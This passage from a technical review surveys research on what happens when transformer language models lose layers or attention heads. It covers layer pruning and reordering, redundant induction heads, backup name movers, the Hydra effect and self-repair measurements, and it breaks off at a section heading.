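In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) compare a transformer's middle layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line, each adding a few strokes or none. They kept the first and last few layers of Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model, and changed how the model ran the layers in between, without retraining. They measured performance as the median score over five benchmarks, rescaled so that guessing scored 0 and the intact model 1. The table lists the changes from least to most harmful.

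| Change | How the middle layers run |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All read the same input; the model averages their outputs and feeds the average back through them, three passes in total |
| Random order | One after another, in a shuffled order |
| Reverse order | One after another, from last to first |
| Parallel | All read the same input once, and the model averages their outputs |
| Skip | Not at all |
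| Repeat | The centre layer runs in place of every one of them |

A layer in the wrong position is better than no layer, which agrees with the swap results. Replacing the middle layers with copies of one of them quickly reduced performance to the level of guessing. The copies should have worked nearly as well as the originals if all the middle layers performed the same correcting step, so Sun and colleagues conclude that these layers share a way of representing information but perform different functions. They also found that the repeated layer pushed the residual stream away from the states that later layers normally receive, so some of the damage comes from too much of one layer's output rather than from the loss of the other layers' functions.

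Repetition had a milder effect in Lad and colleagues' experiments because they kept all the original layers. They ran each layer in a block of five twice, which made the final prediction more confident when the block was in the second half of the network. Benchmark scores also improved when the block was at 80–90% of the network's depth. This fits a sharpening stage in which another pass pushes the prediction further in the same direction. But when Sun and colleagues ran layers of Llama 2 7B two or three times, the modified model never outperformed the intact one, so the improvement may be specific to certain models or depths.

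The success of the looped version is harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues suggest that some layers contribute only after others have written something for them to read, as a painter of wheels might wait for the body of a car. That would be evidence that layers respond to one another. But averaging has a side effect. If $M$ layers read the same $x$, their average output is

$$x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x),$$

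so each layer contributes only $1/M$ of what it would have added by itself. More passes restore the missing size, even if no layer responds to any other. The best number of passes was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers, as this explanation predicts.

### Removing the deep layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted consecutive layers in much larger numbers. To choose a block of $n$ layers, they measured the angle between the residual stream on entering the block and on leaving it, at the last token of each text:

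$$d(x_l, x_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi} \arccos\left(\frac{x_l \cdot x_{l+n}}{\lVert x_l\rVert\,\lVert x_{l+n}\rVert}\right).$$

A distance of 0 means the block doesn't change the stream's direction, and a distance of 0.5 means the block rotates it by 90 degrees. They removed the block with the smallest distance and connected the layers on either side. In some runs they then "healed" the model by fine-tuning it briefly on ordinary web text. The smallest distances were usually in the deeper layers, but any block that included the final layer had a large distance.

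The main test was MMLU, a four-choice exam on many subjects, where guessing scores 25%. Accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped suddenly to chance. The drop came with 45–55% of the layers removed for Llama 2 models, about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Healing delayed the drop only slightly.

As layers are deleted, a multiple-choice score can stay flat and then collapse even if the layers aren't redundant. The pattern looks like redundancy because removing all the layers together lowers the score far more than the separate drops added up. But if the right option leads by 3 logits and each deleted layer takes away 0.2, the answer remains correct for 14 deletions and fails on the sixteenth. The loss on ordinary text has no such threshold, and in the healed models it rose slowly and steadily, even where MMLU accuracy collapsed. In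 the unhealed models, the loss rose sharply at about that point. That would fit either redundancy or a growing mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap, which fine-tuning could repair.

The comparison with a simpler method suggests that mismatch matters. When Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers except the last, without measuring angles, performance fell rapidly. After healing, it was nearly as good as with the block chosen by angle. Because healing changes the weights, this recovery shows that further training can make up for the lost layers, but it does not show that the original network already contained a substitute.

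### Where deletion hurts most

Removing layers harmed MMLU answers much less than calculation. When Gromov and colleagues pruned Llama 2 70B, its scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, started to fall with the first layers they removed. The model writes out its reasoning on GSM8K, so they considered whether the longer answers were responsible. But when the model also wrote out its reasoning on MMLU, its accuracy still stayed flat. They conclude that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts.

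Sun and colleagues also found GSM8K among the most sensitive benchmarks, though they count HellaSwag among the tasks that depend less on layer order. In one of their examples, Llama 2 7B with a few layers running in parallel set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 and 42 × 3 as 142.

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested whether such errors come from arithmetic itself. Removing a single layer at certain depths severely reduced scores on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming test, while summaries of news articles remained comparatively good. The sensitive layers were deep in Qwen models and in the middle of Llama models. The pruned models also lost accuracy on 200 bare sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, which need no reading comprehension or written reasoning, and the layers responsible largely matched those that mattered for GSM8K. A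 deletion that barely affects average text can therefore remove something a particular calculation relies on. Arithmetic may suffer more partly because a single wrong digit ruins an answer, while a slightly worse word does little harm to a summary.

### Late layers that matter but don't interact

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured something that benchmark scores leave out, which is how much the remaining layers change when one is missing. Write $\Delta_l$ for everything layer $l$ adds to the stream in the intact run, and $\bar\Delta_l$ for what it adds after they skip an earlier layer. Their measure is the relative change,

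$$\frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \bar\Delta_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}.$$

A value of 0 means layer $l$ writes exactly what it wrote before. They took the largest value across all token positions and ten GSM8K problems, because some layers may do their work only occasionally.

Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B substantially changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, but affected the next-token prediction about as much. When they skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later ones, the second half hardly mattered, apart from a few layers at the very top. The logit lens readout also began to approach the final answer around the middle of the model. They conclude that the second half refines the current prediction through important but mostly independent contributions.

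This resembles the earlier example of a network of fixed additions, which does not compensate for a missing layer. The result also agrees with Patrawala and colleagues, who found the opposition between neighbouring layers mostly in the first two thirds of the network. But a small relative change doesn't rule out compensation, because the measure covers the whole vector a layer writes. A change of a few percent could still restore much of a lost logit if it lay along the answer's direction. Researchers have observed such compensation after deleting attention layers, and call it the Hydra effect.

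Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models use more layers for harder problems. The models relied on roughly the same depths for questions that need several steps of reasoning as for simpler ones. This is compatible with the fragility of arithmetic, since a calculation can depend on a particular layer even if longer calculations don't need more layers. In another experiment, they fitted linear maps from each layer of a small Qwen model to each layer of a larger one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads much the same computation over more, smaller steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports similar under-use of depth in Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained for reasoning.

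*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) proposes a single score for how much of its depth a model uses. Across eight models, those with low scores relative to their number of layers tended to tolerate more deletions. However, a low score for a whole model does not identify which layers are dispensable. Ranking layers by how much removing each one changed the score predicted harmless deletions less well than Block Influence, an existing local measure.

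### From layers to heads

When a model still answers correctly without a layer, the layer may have added little, other components may have compensated for its removal, or the benchmark may be too coarse to detect the loss.

| What the deleted layer did | Its direct effect | Logit difference afterwards | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added little | 0.2 | 4.8 | Correct |
| Added much, and later layers made up most of the loss | 2 | 4.8 | Correct |
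| Added much, and nothing made up the loss | 2 | 3 | Correct |

Accuracy is the same in every row. The logit difference measures the uncompensated loss, but it can be the same for a layer that contributes little and one whose loss is mostly compensated. Distinguishing the two also requires measuring the layer's direct effect in the intact run, which was not reported with any of the deletion scores above. The pruning results are especially hard to interpret as evidence of redundancy because Gromov and colleagues chose the blocks that changed the stream's direction least, and such blocks may simply add little.

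Layer-deletion results are also hard to apply to single heads. A layer's heads can work against each other, so the harm from deleting the whole layer does not set an upper limit on the harm from removing one head. In the IOI task, layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains both the name mover 10.0 and the negative name mover 10.7. Deleting the layer removes their opposing effects, and the total may be small even if each is large. It also removes the layer's MLP and four of the eight backup name movers, all of which remain when only 10.0 is ablated.

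Averages over ordinary text can also hide a head's role. A head that copies names has little effect in most sentences, so removing it would hardly change perplexity even if no other head could replace it. Conversely, the severe damage from deleting the first layer doesn't show that any of its heads is irreplaceable, because the loss of the layer's MLP may cause most of that damage.

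## Removing attention heads singly and in groups

Deleting a whole layer can't show whether one of its heads could have replaced another. Experiments on individual heads can, but "redundant" has at least three meanings in this research. Two heads may hold the same information, so that the same fact can be read from either one's output. They may perform the same function, so that either one alone would push the model toward the same answer. Or each may compensate when the other is removed, so that removing both reduces performance by more than the sum of the reductions from removing each one separately.

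Heads can be redundant in one sense but not another. Two heads might both carry the fact that "John" appears twice, while later components read it from only one of them. Two heads might both copy "Mary" while the model needs both for "Mary" to outscore "John", so removing either one breaks the answer. A backup name mover compensates for a lost head, although it does little of that head's work in the intact model.

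Researchers test each meaning differently. For shared information, they compare the heads' attention patterns or outputs, or train a small classifier (a probe) to recover a fact from each output. For shared function, they switch off all the heads in a group except one and measure how well the model performs. The third test is the only one that measures redundancy as defined here. To find out whether heads compensate for one another's loss, researchers remove heads $A$ and $B$ separately, then together, and check whether the joint damage $D_{AB}$ exceeds $D_A + D_B$.

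### Heads with similar attention patterns

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained many small GPT-style models and compared the heads within each layer. For every prompt, they calculated the cosine between two heads' full matrices of attention weights. Heads in the early and late layers were the most similar to others in their layer, and heads in the middle layers were the most distinct.

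Similar attention patterns are only weak evidence that two heads carry the same information, because heads that attend to the same token can copy different things from it. The cosine similarity between two heads' patterns is also always above zero, because a head can attend only to the current and earlier tokens, so at the first token every head puts all its weight on that token. This makes all heads look somewhat alike on short prompts.

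Several heads can also track the same grammatical relation. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, found this in the encoder of a translation model, the part that reads the source sentence. They measured how often a head's largest attention weight fell on a word in a given relation. In one English–Russian model, the best head for finding a verb's object was right 78% of the time, against 41% for always guessing the most common relative position.

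A probe would test the heads' outputs directly, but a positive result would be weak evidence. Any fact an early layer writes to the residual stream is available to every later head, so a probe could find it in many heads' outputs even if no later component used those copies. The classifiers that Lad and colleagues trained on word meanings can't show what individual heads output, because they take the whole stream as input.

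### Pruning without retraining

The first large experiments on removing heads came from work on making models smaller. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zero-ablated the 96 encoder heads of a trained English–French translation model one at a time. The model had 16 heads in every attention layer. It scored 36.05 when intact on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the score significantly, and half of those raised it. The largest change was a fall of 0.53. With 96 tests at a threshold of $p < 0.01$, about one would be significant by chance.

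Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model". As with deleted layers, the score alone doesn't show whether a head adds nothing or others compensate for its removal.

They also cut each layer down to its single best head, one layer at a time. For most layers, this lowered the model's score only a little. But cutting the last layer of encoder-decoder attention, which the half of the model that writes the translation uses to read the source sentence, lowered the score by 13.56 BLEU, more than a third. No single head in that layer could replace all sixteen. In BERT, a 144-head model tested on whether one sentence follows from another, cutting any one layer to its best head did not significantly reduce accuracy.

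Removing heads across the whole network was less forgiving. To decide the order, Michel and colleagues scored each head by

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left| h \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} \right| ,$$

where $h$ is the head's output and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. This is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if the head's output shrank to zero. Starting with the lowest scores, they could remove 20% of the heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without a noticeable loss, which is about 58 heads in each case. Beyond that, performance fell sharply.

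The order of removal would produce some of the sharp fall whether or not redundancy was running out, because the highest-scoring heads were removed last. A more telling result came when they repeated the pruning in order of the damage each head had caused when removed alone. This order worked less well than $I_h$. If the separate damages simply added up, removing the least damaging heads first would be the best possible order. Noise partly explains this result, since most of the single-head changes were too small to distinguish from zero.

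The spare heads seem to develop during training. In a smaller German–English model, Michel and colleagues found that removing heads after one or two passes through the training data lowered the score in proportion to the number removed. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the score.

### Pruning with further training

Voita and colleagues went much further, keeping only 10 of 48 encoder heads and losing 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, they kept 4 heads and lost 0.25 BLEU. But they changed the network's weights as they pruned it.

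They multiplied the output of each head by a gate $g_h$ that could close to 0 or open to 1, and continued training the finished model on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0) .$$

The second term penalizes the model for each head that is likely to stay open, and a larger $\lambda$ closes more heads. The encoder's other weights kept adjusting while the gates closed. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that it could not adapt to compensate for the lost heads.

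The function of the removed heads moved to other encoder heads. When few heads remained, some that had previously attended to the neighbouring word also began to track grammatical relations. The experiment therefore shows that further training can produce an encoder that works with 10 heads, but it is weak evidence on whether the original 10 would have worked without that training. Michel and colleagues provide a rough comparison from a different translation model. With about 20% of its encoder heads and no retraining, it still scored around 30, a drop of 6 points compared with 0.15 for the retrained encoder.

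The last heads to be pruned mostly had a recognisable role. A subtitle model with 17 heads left still had every role that Voita and colleagues had identified. This suggests that the specialised heads did something the encoder couldn't easily relearn elsewhere, and it counts against the idea that all heads are interchangeable.

Extra heads may also help a model learn, even if it can later do without them. When Voita and colleagues pruned heads throughout a translation model, one of the smallest versions scored 28.90 BLEU, compared with 29.6 for the full model. A network with the same few heads in the same layers scored 28.41 when they trained it from scratch.

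*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) uses a toy model in which the number of spare heads is predictable. A network with $H$ heads learned data with $F$ hidden features, and pruning could remove about $H - F$ heads without a significant loss, leaving roughly one head per feature. The pruning also scaled up the output of the remaining heads to keep its size constant, which does not happen when a head is removed from a frozen language model.

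### Eight induction heads in one layer

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration of attention heads sharing a function, in a network small enough to test every combination of heads that matters. The network is a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, trained on a lookup task. Each sequence shows a handwritten character and its label, a second character and its label, and then one of the two characters again. The network has to produce that character's label. The labels are random in every sequence, so the network can't memorise them.

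The model solves the task with two kinds of head also seen in the IOI task. Previous-token heads in the first layer mark each label with its character, and induction heads in the second layer find the label that matches the final character and copy it to the output. All eight second-layer heads learned to do this to some degree, Head 3 most strongly.

| Second-layer heads left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
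| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except one of the weaker heads | Almost unchanged |
| All except Head 3 | About 98% |
| Head 3 alone | About 98% |

Singh and colleagues also describe the loss from removing Head 3 as 1%, so the figures are approximate. Head 3 nearly solves the task by itself, but removing it causes little loss because the other seven heads nearly solve the task without it. Singh and colleagues warn that researchers who only knock heads out can wrongly conclude that a component doesn't perform a function.

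None of this requires the other heads to react, because the other seven are in the same final layer and their outputs don't change when Head 3 is ablated. As with the MMLU scores of pruned models, accuracy falls only where the remaining components no longer score the right answer above the alternatives. The small drop in accuracy also understates the change, because the error rate rose from one in 10,000 to one or two in 100.

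Singh and colleagues then retrained the network eight times from the same starting weights, each time keeping only one of the eight second-layer heads active. Every version reached near-perfect performance on its training data, though more slowly than the full network. Head 3 learned fastest by itself, which may be why it became the strongest when all eight trained together.

The three questions about a head therefore have separate answers in this small network. Head 3 is active, the behaviour mostly survives its removal when the weights are frozen, and training can produce a network that does without it. The damage of 1% would have been a poor guide to whether the head was active. The first layer also had redundant heads. Each of its three previous-token heads was enough by itself to raise at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance.

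### Groups of induction heads in pretrained models

Pretrained language models also have several induction heads, but these sit in different layers and work alongside hundreds of other heads. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) used only the weights to look for groups of heads that work together. For each pair of heads in different layers, Wang calculated how well the directions the earlier head writes line up with those the later one reads, then sorted strongly linked heads into communities. In GPT-2 small, one community of 30 heads contained the five strongest induction heads and two of the three name movers from the IOI task.

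To measure copying, Wang used prompts of 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. The model can't predict the first block, and can predict the second only by copying. The induction gain is the difference between its average losses on the two blocks. For GPT-2 small, the losses were 12.61 and 0.21, a gain of 12.40. Mean-ablating the five induction heads changed the losses to 12.51 and 7.65, which reduced the gain to 4.86, a drop of 60.8%.

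The table gives the percentage of the gain that each ablation destroyed in six models. The controls are random sets the same size as the community.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Community without its induction heads | Whole community | Control from the same layers | Control from outside the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8 | 72.9 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
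| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7 | 75.4 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6 | 102.0 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 | 63.7 | 100.5 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia 160M | 25 | 60.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 443 | 41.3 | 96.9 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

Removing the five heads that looked most responsible for copying left some copying in every model, and nearly all of it in GPT-2 medium and large. Wang attributes this to compensation, but the larger models may have more heads that perform induction, as the toy network did. Five heads are a much smaller share of the 720 in GPT-2 large than of the 144 in GPT-2 small.

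Wang says that removing the whole community destroys far more than the sum of removing its parts. In GPT-2 small, that depends on how the community is divided. Removing the five induction heads destroys 60.8% and removing the other 25 heads destroys 72.9%. These add up to 133.7%, well above the 94.7% destroyed by removing the whole community. Within the group of 25, however, removing only head 4.11, the main previous-token head, destroys 1.9% and removing the other 24 destroys 13.5%, while removing all 25 destroys 72.9%.

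The likely explanation is that copying takes two steps. Heads that perform the same step can compensate for one another, so head 4.11 seems nearly useless until the others are removed. Heads that perform successive steps can't, because an induction head has nothing to match if no earlier head has marked the previous tokens. Breaking either step stops the copying, and breaking both adds little. The damage from removing heads one at a time can therefore add up to more or less than the damage from removing them together, and a group that includes both kinds of relation can give either result. The total damage is also limited, because an ablation can't destroy much more than all of the gain.

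The controls make the results for some of the larger models hard to interpret. In Pythia 2.8B, the community contains 443 of 1,024 heads, including more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers. A random set from the same layers therefore has to include 222 community heads, and ablating it destroys 90.5% of the gain. Ablating the control set from outside the community destroys only 2.9%, but its heads come from different layers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the community from the effect of depth. In GPT-Neo, ablating random sets does nearly as much harm as ablating the community, and Wang treats that model as a caveat. In GPT-2 large, ablating the community also raises the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, which suggests general damage. The strongest evidence comes from GPT-2 small and medium, where ablating random sets has almost no effect.

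### Gradients and joint ablations

The formula for $I_h$ estimates a head's importance from gradients in the intact network, so no head has to be removed. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested a cruder gradient score, the size of the gradient with respect to a component's own weights. Ye trained four-layer transformers to sort or reverse lists of three to seven numbers, and tested them on longer lists. Ye ranked each network's 20 components (16 heads and 4 MLPs) by the gradient score and by the accuracy lost when each was mean-ablated. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72 on reversal but only 0.27 on sorting.

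Ye calls components "Gradient Bloats" if they rank much higher by gradient than by ablation, and "Hidden Heroes" if the opposite is true. In the sorting networks, removing one Bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average. Removing a network's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8 points, which Ye describes as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict.

That ratio overstates redundancy because it divides the joint loss by the average loss from one component, when it should divide by the sum of the separate losses. Across ten sorting networks, 35 heads met Ye's threshold for Bloats, or 3.5 per network, so the separate losses would add up to about 11 points. The joint loss is about four times that sum. It also varied widely. In one network, removing Bloats separately did not reduce accuracy on average, but removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero. In another,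 the separate losses averaged 9 points and the joint loss was only 14.

The joint result also undermines the name "Bloat". Ye treats single ablation as the true measure of importance and the gradient as the measure that fails, but the components that the gradient ranked highly mattered a great deal as a group. In the sorting networks, removing the two most extreme Bloats lowered performance by 25.4 points, and removing the two most extreme Heroes lowered it by 13.9. In the reversal networks, removing the Heroes had the larger effect, at 36.4 points compared with 10.1 for the Bloats.

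Neither gradients nor single-head ablations can detect this kind of redundancy by themselves. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to one head, and a single ablation measures the effect of removing it, in both cases while all the other components are running. Two networks can have identical gradients and identical damage from each single-head ablation, yet differ in how much their performance drops when several heads are removed at once.

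### Small sets of heads that models cannot spare

By contrast, some recent results show that removing a few heads can sharply lower a model's score on a particular task. Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, zero-ablated five heads at a time in six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They chose the five by fitting a regression to the results of random group ablations. In Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 784 heads, removing five cut the score on GSM8K's school mathematics problems by 60.5 percentage points, while the average over four general benchmarks fell by 1 point. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same procedure lowered the GSM8K score by 40.6 points. Removing a different five heads from that model cut its score by 80 points on a test of whether it would swear when asked.

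The scores fell, so other heads could not make up for the loss of those five. Two heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 15.13 and 16.21, together accounted for a drop of 35 points. Earlier work on arithmetic in the same model had found that 16.21 tends to attend to the first number in a sum and 15.13 to the second. The two heads seem to do different jobs, so neither can substitute for the other.

Removing a single head could be just as damaging. Without head 1.29, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81 points lower on mathematics, 63 lower on programming and 38 lower on general tests. The model began to repeat itself, and on programming questions it kept returning the same function for testing whether a number is prime. Bair and colleagues found such "universal heads" in the first two layers of several models. In two smaller Llama models, removing one head reduced accuracy on MMLU and on a test of hazardous knowledge to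 the level of guessing, while scores on three other benchmarks barely changed. Bair and colleagues suspect that the model needs this head for a particular multiple-choice format rather than for the knowledge itself.

Part of this damage may be spoofing, since Bair and colleagues used only zero ablation. The concern is greatest for universal heads. One of them, 0.31, attends overwhelmingly to the start-of-text token, so its output may be nearly the same on every prompt, and later layers may rely on it as a constant. Spoofing is a weaker explanation for the arithmetic heads, because a general disturbance of the stream should also have hurt the other benchmarks.

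Damage from removing a small set doesn't rule out redundancy within the set, either. If two heads can each compensate for the loss of the other, removing both will do a lot of damage even though removing only one would not. Bair and colleagues' results in Llama 3.1 8B suggest such interactions. Removing the five heads that did the most damage when removed individually lowered the swearing score by 59.9 points. When they instead chose the heads one by one, remeasuring every remaining head after each removal, they found five that lowered it by 87.5. If the damages had added up, the two methods would have chosen the same heads.

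The same reasoning applies to other specialized heads. Retrieval heads find a relevant passage in a long prompt and copy from it, and function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task that a few worked examples define. If removing a small set of either kind does serious harm, the heads outside the set can't make up for the loss with the weights frozen. To find out whether any one head in the set is irreplaceable, an experimenter would still have to remove each head separately.

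The results on mathematics nonetheless limit how far one can generalise from induction. When Bair and colleagues removed two heads from Llama 3.1 8B, the model lost much of its ability to do arithmetic, even though hundreds of other heads remained. They also suggest that larger models concentrate their abilities in fewer heads, but their evidence is mixed. Removing five heads lowered the GSM8K score of Qwen 2.5 14B by only 23.3 points, less than half the drop in the 7-billion-parameter version.

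### Do the same heads appear in every training run?

If a head is irreplaceable in the strongest sense, every successful training run should produce a similar head. Bali and colleagues tested this by training the same architecture from different random starting weights, 50 times for models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 5 times for models the size of GPT-2 small. For each head in one run, they found the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of each other run, then averaged those similarities.

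In an 8-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the most stable layer and 0.70 in the least stable one, near the middle. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores only slightly. So some middle-layer heads have no close counterpart in other runs, even though the runs perform about equally well. A model can perform about as well without those particular attention patterns, but it may still need their functions, which other heads could perform differently. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the heads of deeper models more consistent across runs without changing performance much.

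The residual stream after each layer was more consistent across runs than the heads that wrote to it. That fits the idea that different sets of heads add up to much the same total. However, Bali and colleagues used different similarity measures for the streams and the heads, so the two sets of scores aren't on the same scale.

Ye reports more stability. One head in the last layer was a Hidden Hero in 7 of 10 sorting networks, and two heads in the second layer were Bloats in 6 of 10. But a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, since swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the network unchanged. The second layer's four heads had 21 Bloats over the ten runs, so each head would be a Bloat in about five of them by chance. The layer's role recurs from run to run, rather than the role of a particular head.

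Bali and colleagues also compared each head's stability across training runs with how much its removal harmed predictions on ordinary text. The correlations were small and noisy, but in deeper layers the heads that varied most between runs tended to do more harm when removed. The fact that removing a head does great harm in one trained network is therefore not evidence that another run would produce the same head.

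## How later components respond when a head is removed

Removing two heads together can reduce performance by more than the sum of the reductions from removing each alone, but this doesn't show whether either head changed its behavior. The eight induction heads in Singh and colleagues' small network compensated for one another's removal without changing their outputs. To test whether later components respond, researchers ablate a component, rerun the rest of the network, and compare each later component's direct effect with its value in the intact run.

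### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found backup heads while checking that they hadn't missed any name movers. Most groups in their IOI circuit contained several similar heads, so they mean-ablated all three known name movers at once to expose any others. To their surprise, GPT-2 small still did the task, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, even though these three heads raised it most.

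Wang and colleagues then repeated path patching with the name movers still ablated. Heads that had helped only slightly in the intact model were now the main contributors to the answer. The negative name movers reduced the logit difference less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now increased it. They excluded heads that already belonged to another group and kept the eight whose effect on the logit difference was above 2%.

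Four of these eight heads resemble name movers, while heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend about equally to both names and copy both. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 can't be reacting to the ablation, because they are in the same layer as two of the name movers and come before the third. Their input and output are therefore the same whether or not the name movers are ablated. Their measured effect can still change, because path patching let it pass through later MLPs and the final normalisation. A head can therefore belong to the group without changing its behaviour.

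The name "backup" also describes these heads' behavior on the IOI task better than their behavior elsewhere. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, some of these heads move names even when nothing is ablated.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might explain the compensation, because it trains a network to tolerate missing parts, but they did not establish the mechanism. They searched for compensating heads by hand, for one task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns this search into a general method that looks for heads whose ablation matters more after other heads have been removed.

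### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a larger model, a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which should continue with "baseball". For each attention layer and MLP, they measured its direct effect on the logit of the model's top token. They also measured how far that logit fell when they resample-ablated the layer, replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

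McGrath and colleagues expected that ablating a layer would lower the top token's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, because ablation removes that effect and may also remove information that later layers use. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less. To find out why, they ablated one layer and recalculated the direct effects of all the later ones. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 raised the top token's logit much more than it had in the intact run. The direct effects of the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

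The late MLPs responded in a different way. In the intact model, many of them lower the logit of the top token. After the ablation they lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that this kind of response and the Hydra effect can look the same from outside. Suppose that a component contributes $x$ to a logit and later components add $f$, so the total is

$$y = x + f .$$

Let $x$, the component's direct contribution to the logit, be 2 in the intact network and 0 after ablation, and let $f$ be the contribution of the later components. If the later components cancel $x$, then $f = -x$ and the total is 0 in both runs. If they replace the missing contribution, $f$ is 0 in the intact run and 2 after ablation, so the total is 2 in both runs. Ablation leaves the logit unchanged in both networks, but only the second has a backup. In the first, the component had no net effect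 on the logit even before ablation.

To measure the response over all the prompts, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in direct effect in every layer after the ablated attention layer $k$:

$$\mathrm{CE}_k = \sum_{l>k} \Delta \mathrm{DE}(a_l) + \sum_{l \ge k} \Delta \mathrm{DE}(m_l) .$$

Here $a_l$ and $m_l$ are the outputs of the attention layer and MLP in layer $l$. For ablations in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit. For example, if an attention layer had contributed 2 logits, later layers would restore about 1.4. Ablating early layers did a lot of damage, but this measure is not very informative for them because their direct effects were close to zero.

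The size of the lost direct effect tracked the response most closely at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variation. Almost all of the response at that depth came from MLPs that lowered the top token less, so the most regular part of the result is a reduction in erasure. Other attention layers contributed more of the response when the ablated layer was earlier in the network.

This model was trained without any form of dropout, so McGrath and colleagues consider Wang and colleagues' hypothesis disproved. Their result shows that compensation can arise without dropout, though dropout might still strengthen it in GPT-2. They conjecture instead that training itself may occasionally break a component, so a network that tolerates such failures would do better.

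Ablating whole layers can't show which heads are responsible. It also can't show whether layer 20 restores only the lost logit or also the features that later layers would have read from layer 18.

### Measuring the repair of a single head

Rushing and Nanda extended the measurement to single heads and to ordinary text. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}} ,$$

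where the first term is the change in the correct next token's logit and the second is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. For the earlier example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5, whose loss lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The same calculation covers other outcomes for this head.

| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
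| −0.5 | 0 | No net response |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Later changes restore part of the loss |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Later changes restore more than the loss |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Later components work worse without the head |

Rushing and Nanda call the last case downstream breakage and don't count it as repair. The value can be zero even when later components change, because repair in one component can cancel breakage in another.

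They subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary before calculating these quantities, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and so shouldn't count as repair.

Rushing and Nanda ablated heads one at a time in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. They used a million tokens from The Pile, Pythia's training data, for Pythia and for GPT-2 small and medium, and fewer for the other models. Most heads have a substantial direct effect on only a few tokens, so for the comparison across models they averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest. In every model family, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair.

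The repair was imperfect, since the average logit still fell when these heads were ablated. It was also noisy, since the amount varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. In Pythia 410M, later changes partly made up for the loss of heads 22.11 and 20.6 on average, but the recovery on individual tokens ranged from very little to more than the head had contributed. Head 20.14 in the same model often had a large direct effect, but the size of that effect had no clear relationship to the change in the logit.

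McGrath and colleagues had found similar scatter when removing whole layers, which Rushing and Nanda suspected was too drastic. Removing single heads gave equally erratic results. A rule such as "later components restore 70% of a late head's effect" doesn't hold across heads, and even an accurate average for one head is a poor predictor of what happens on a particular prompt.

### Repair through normalisation

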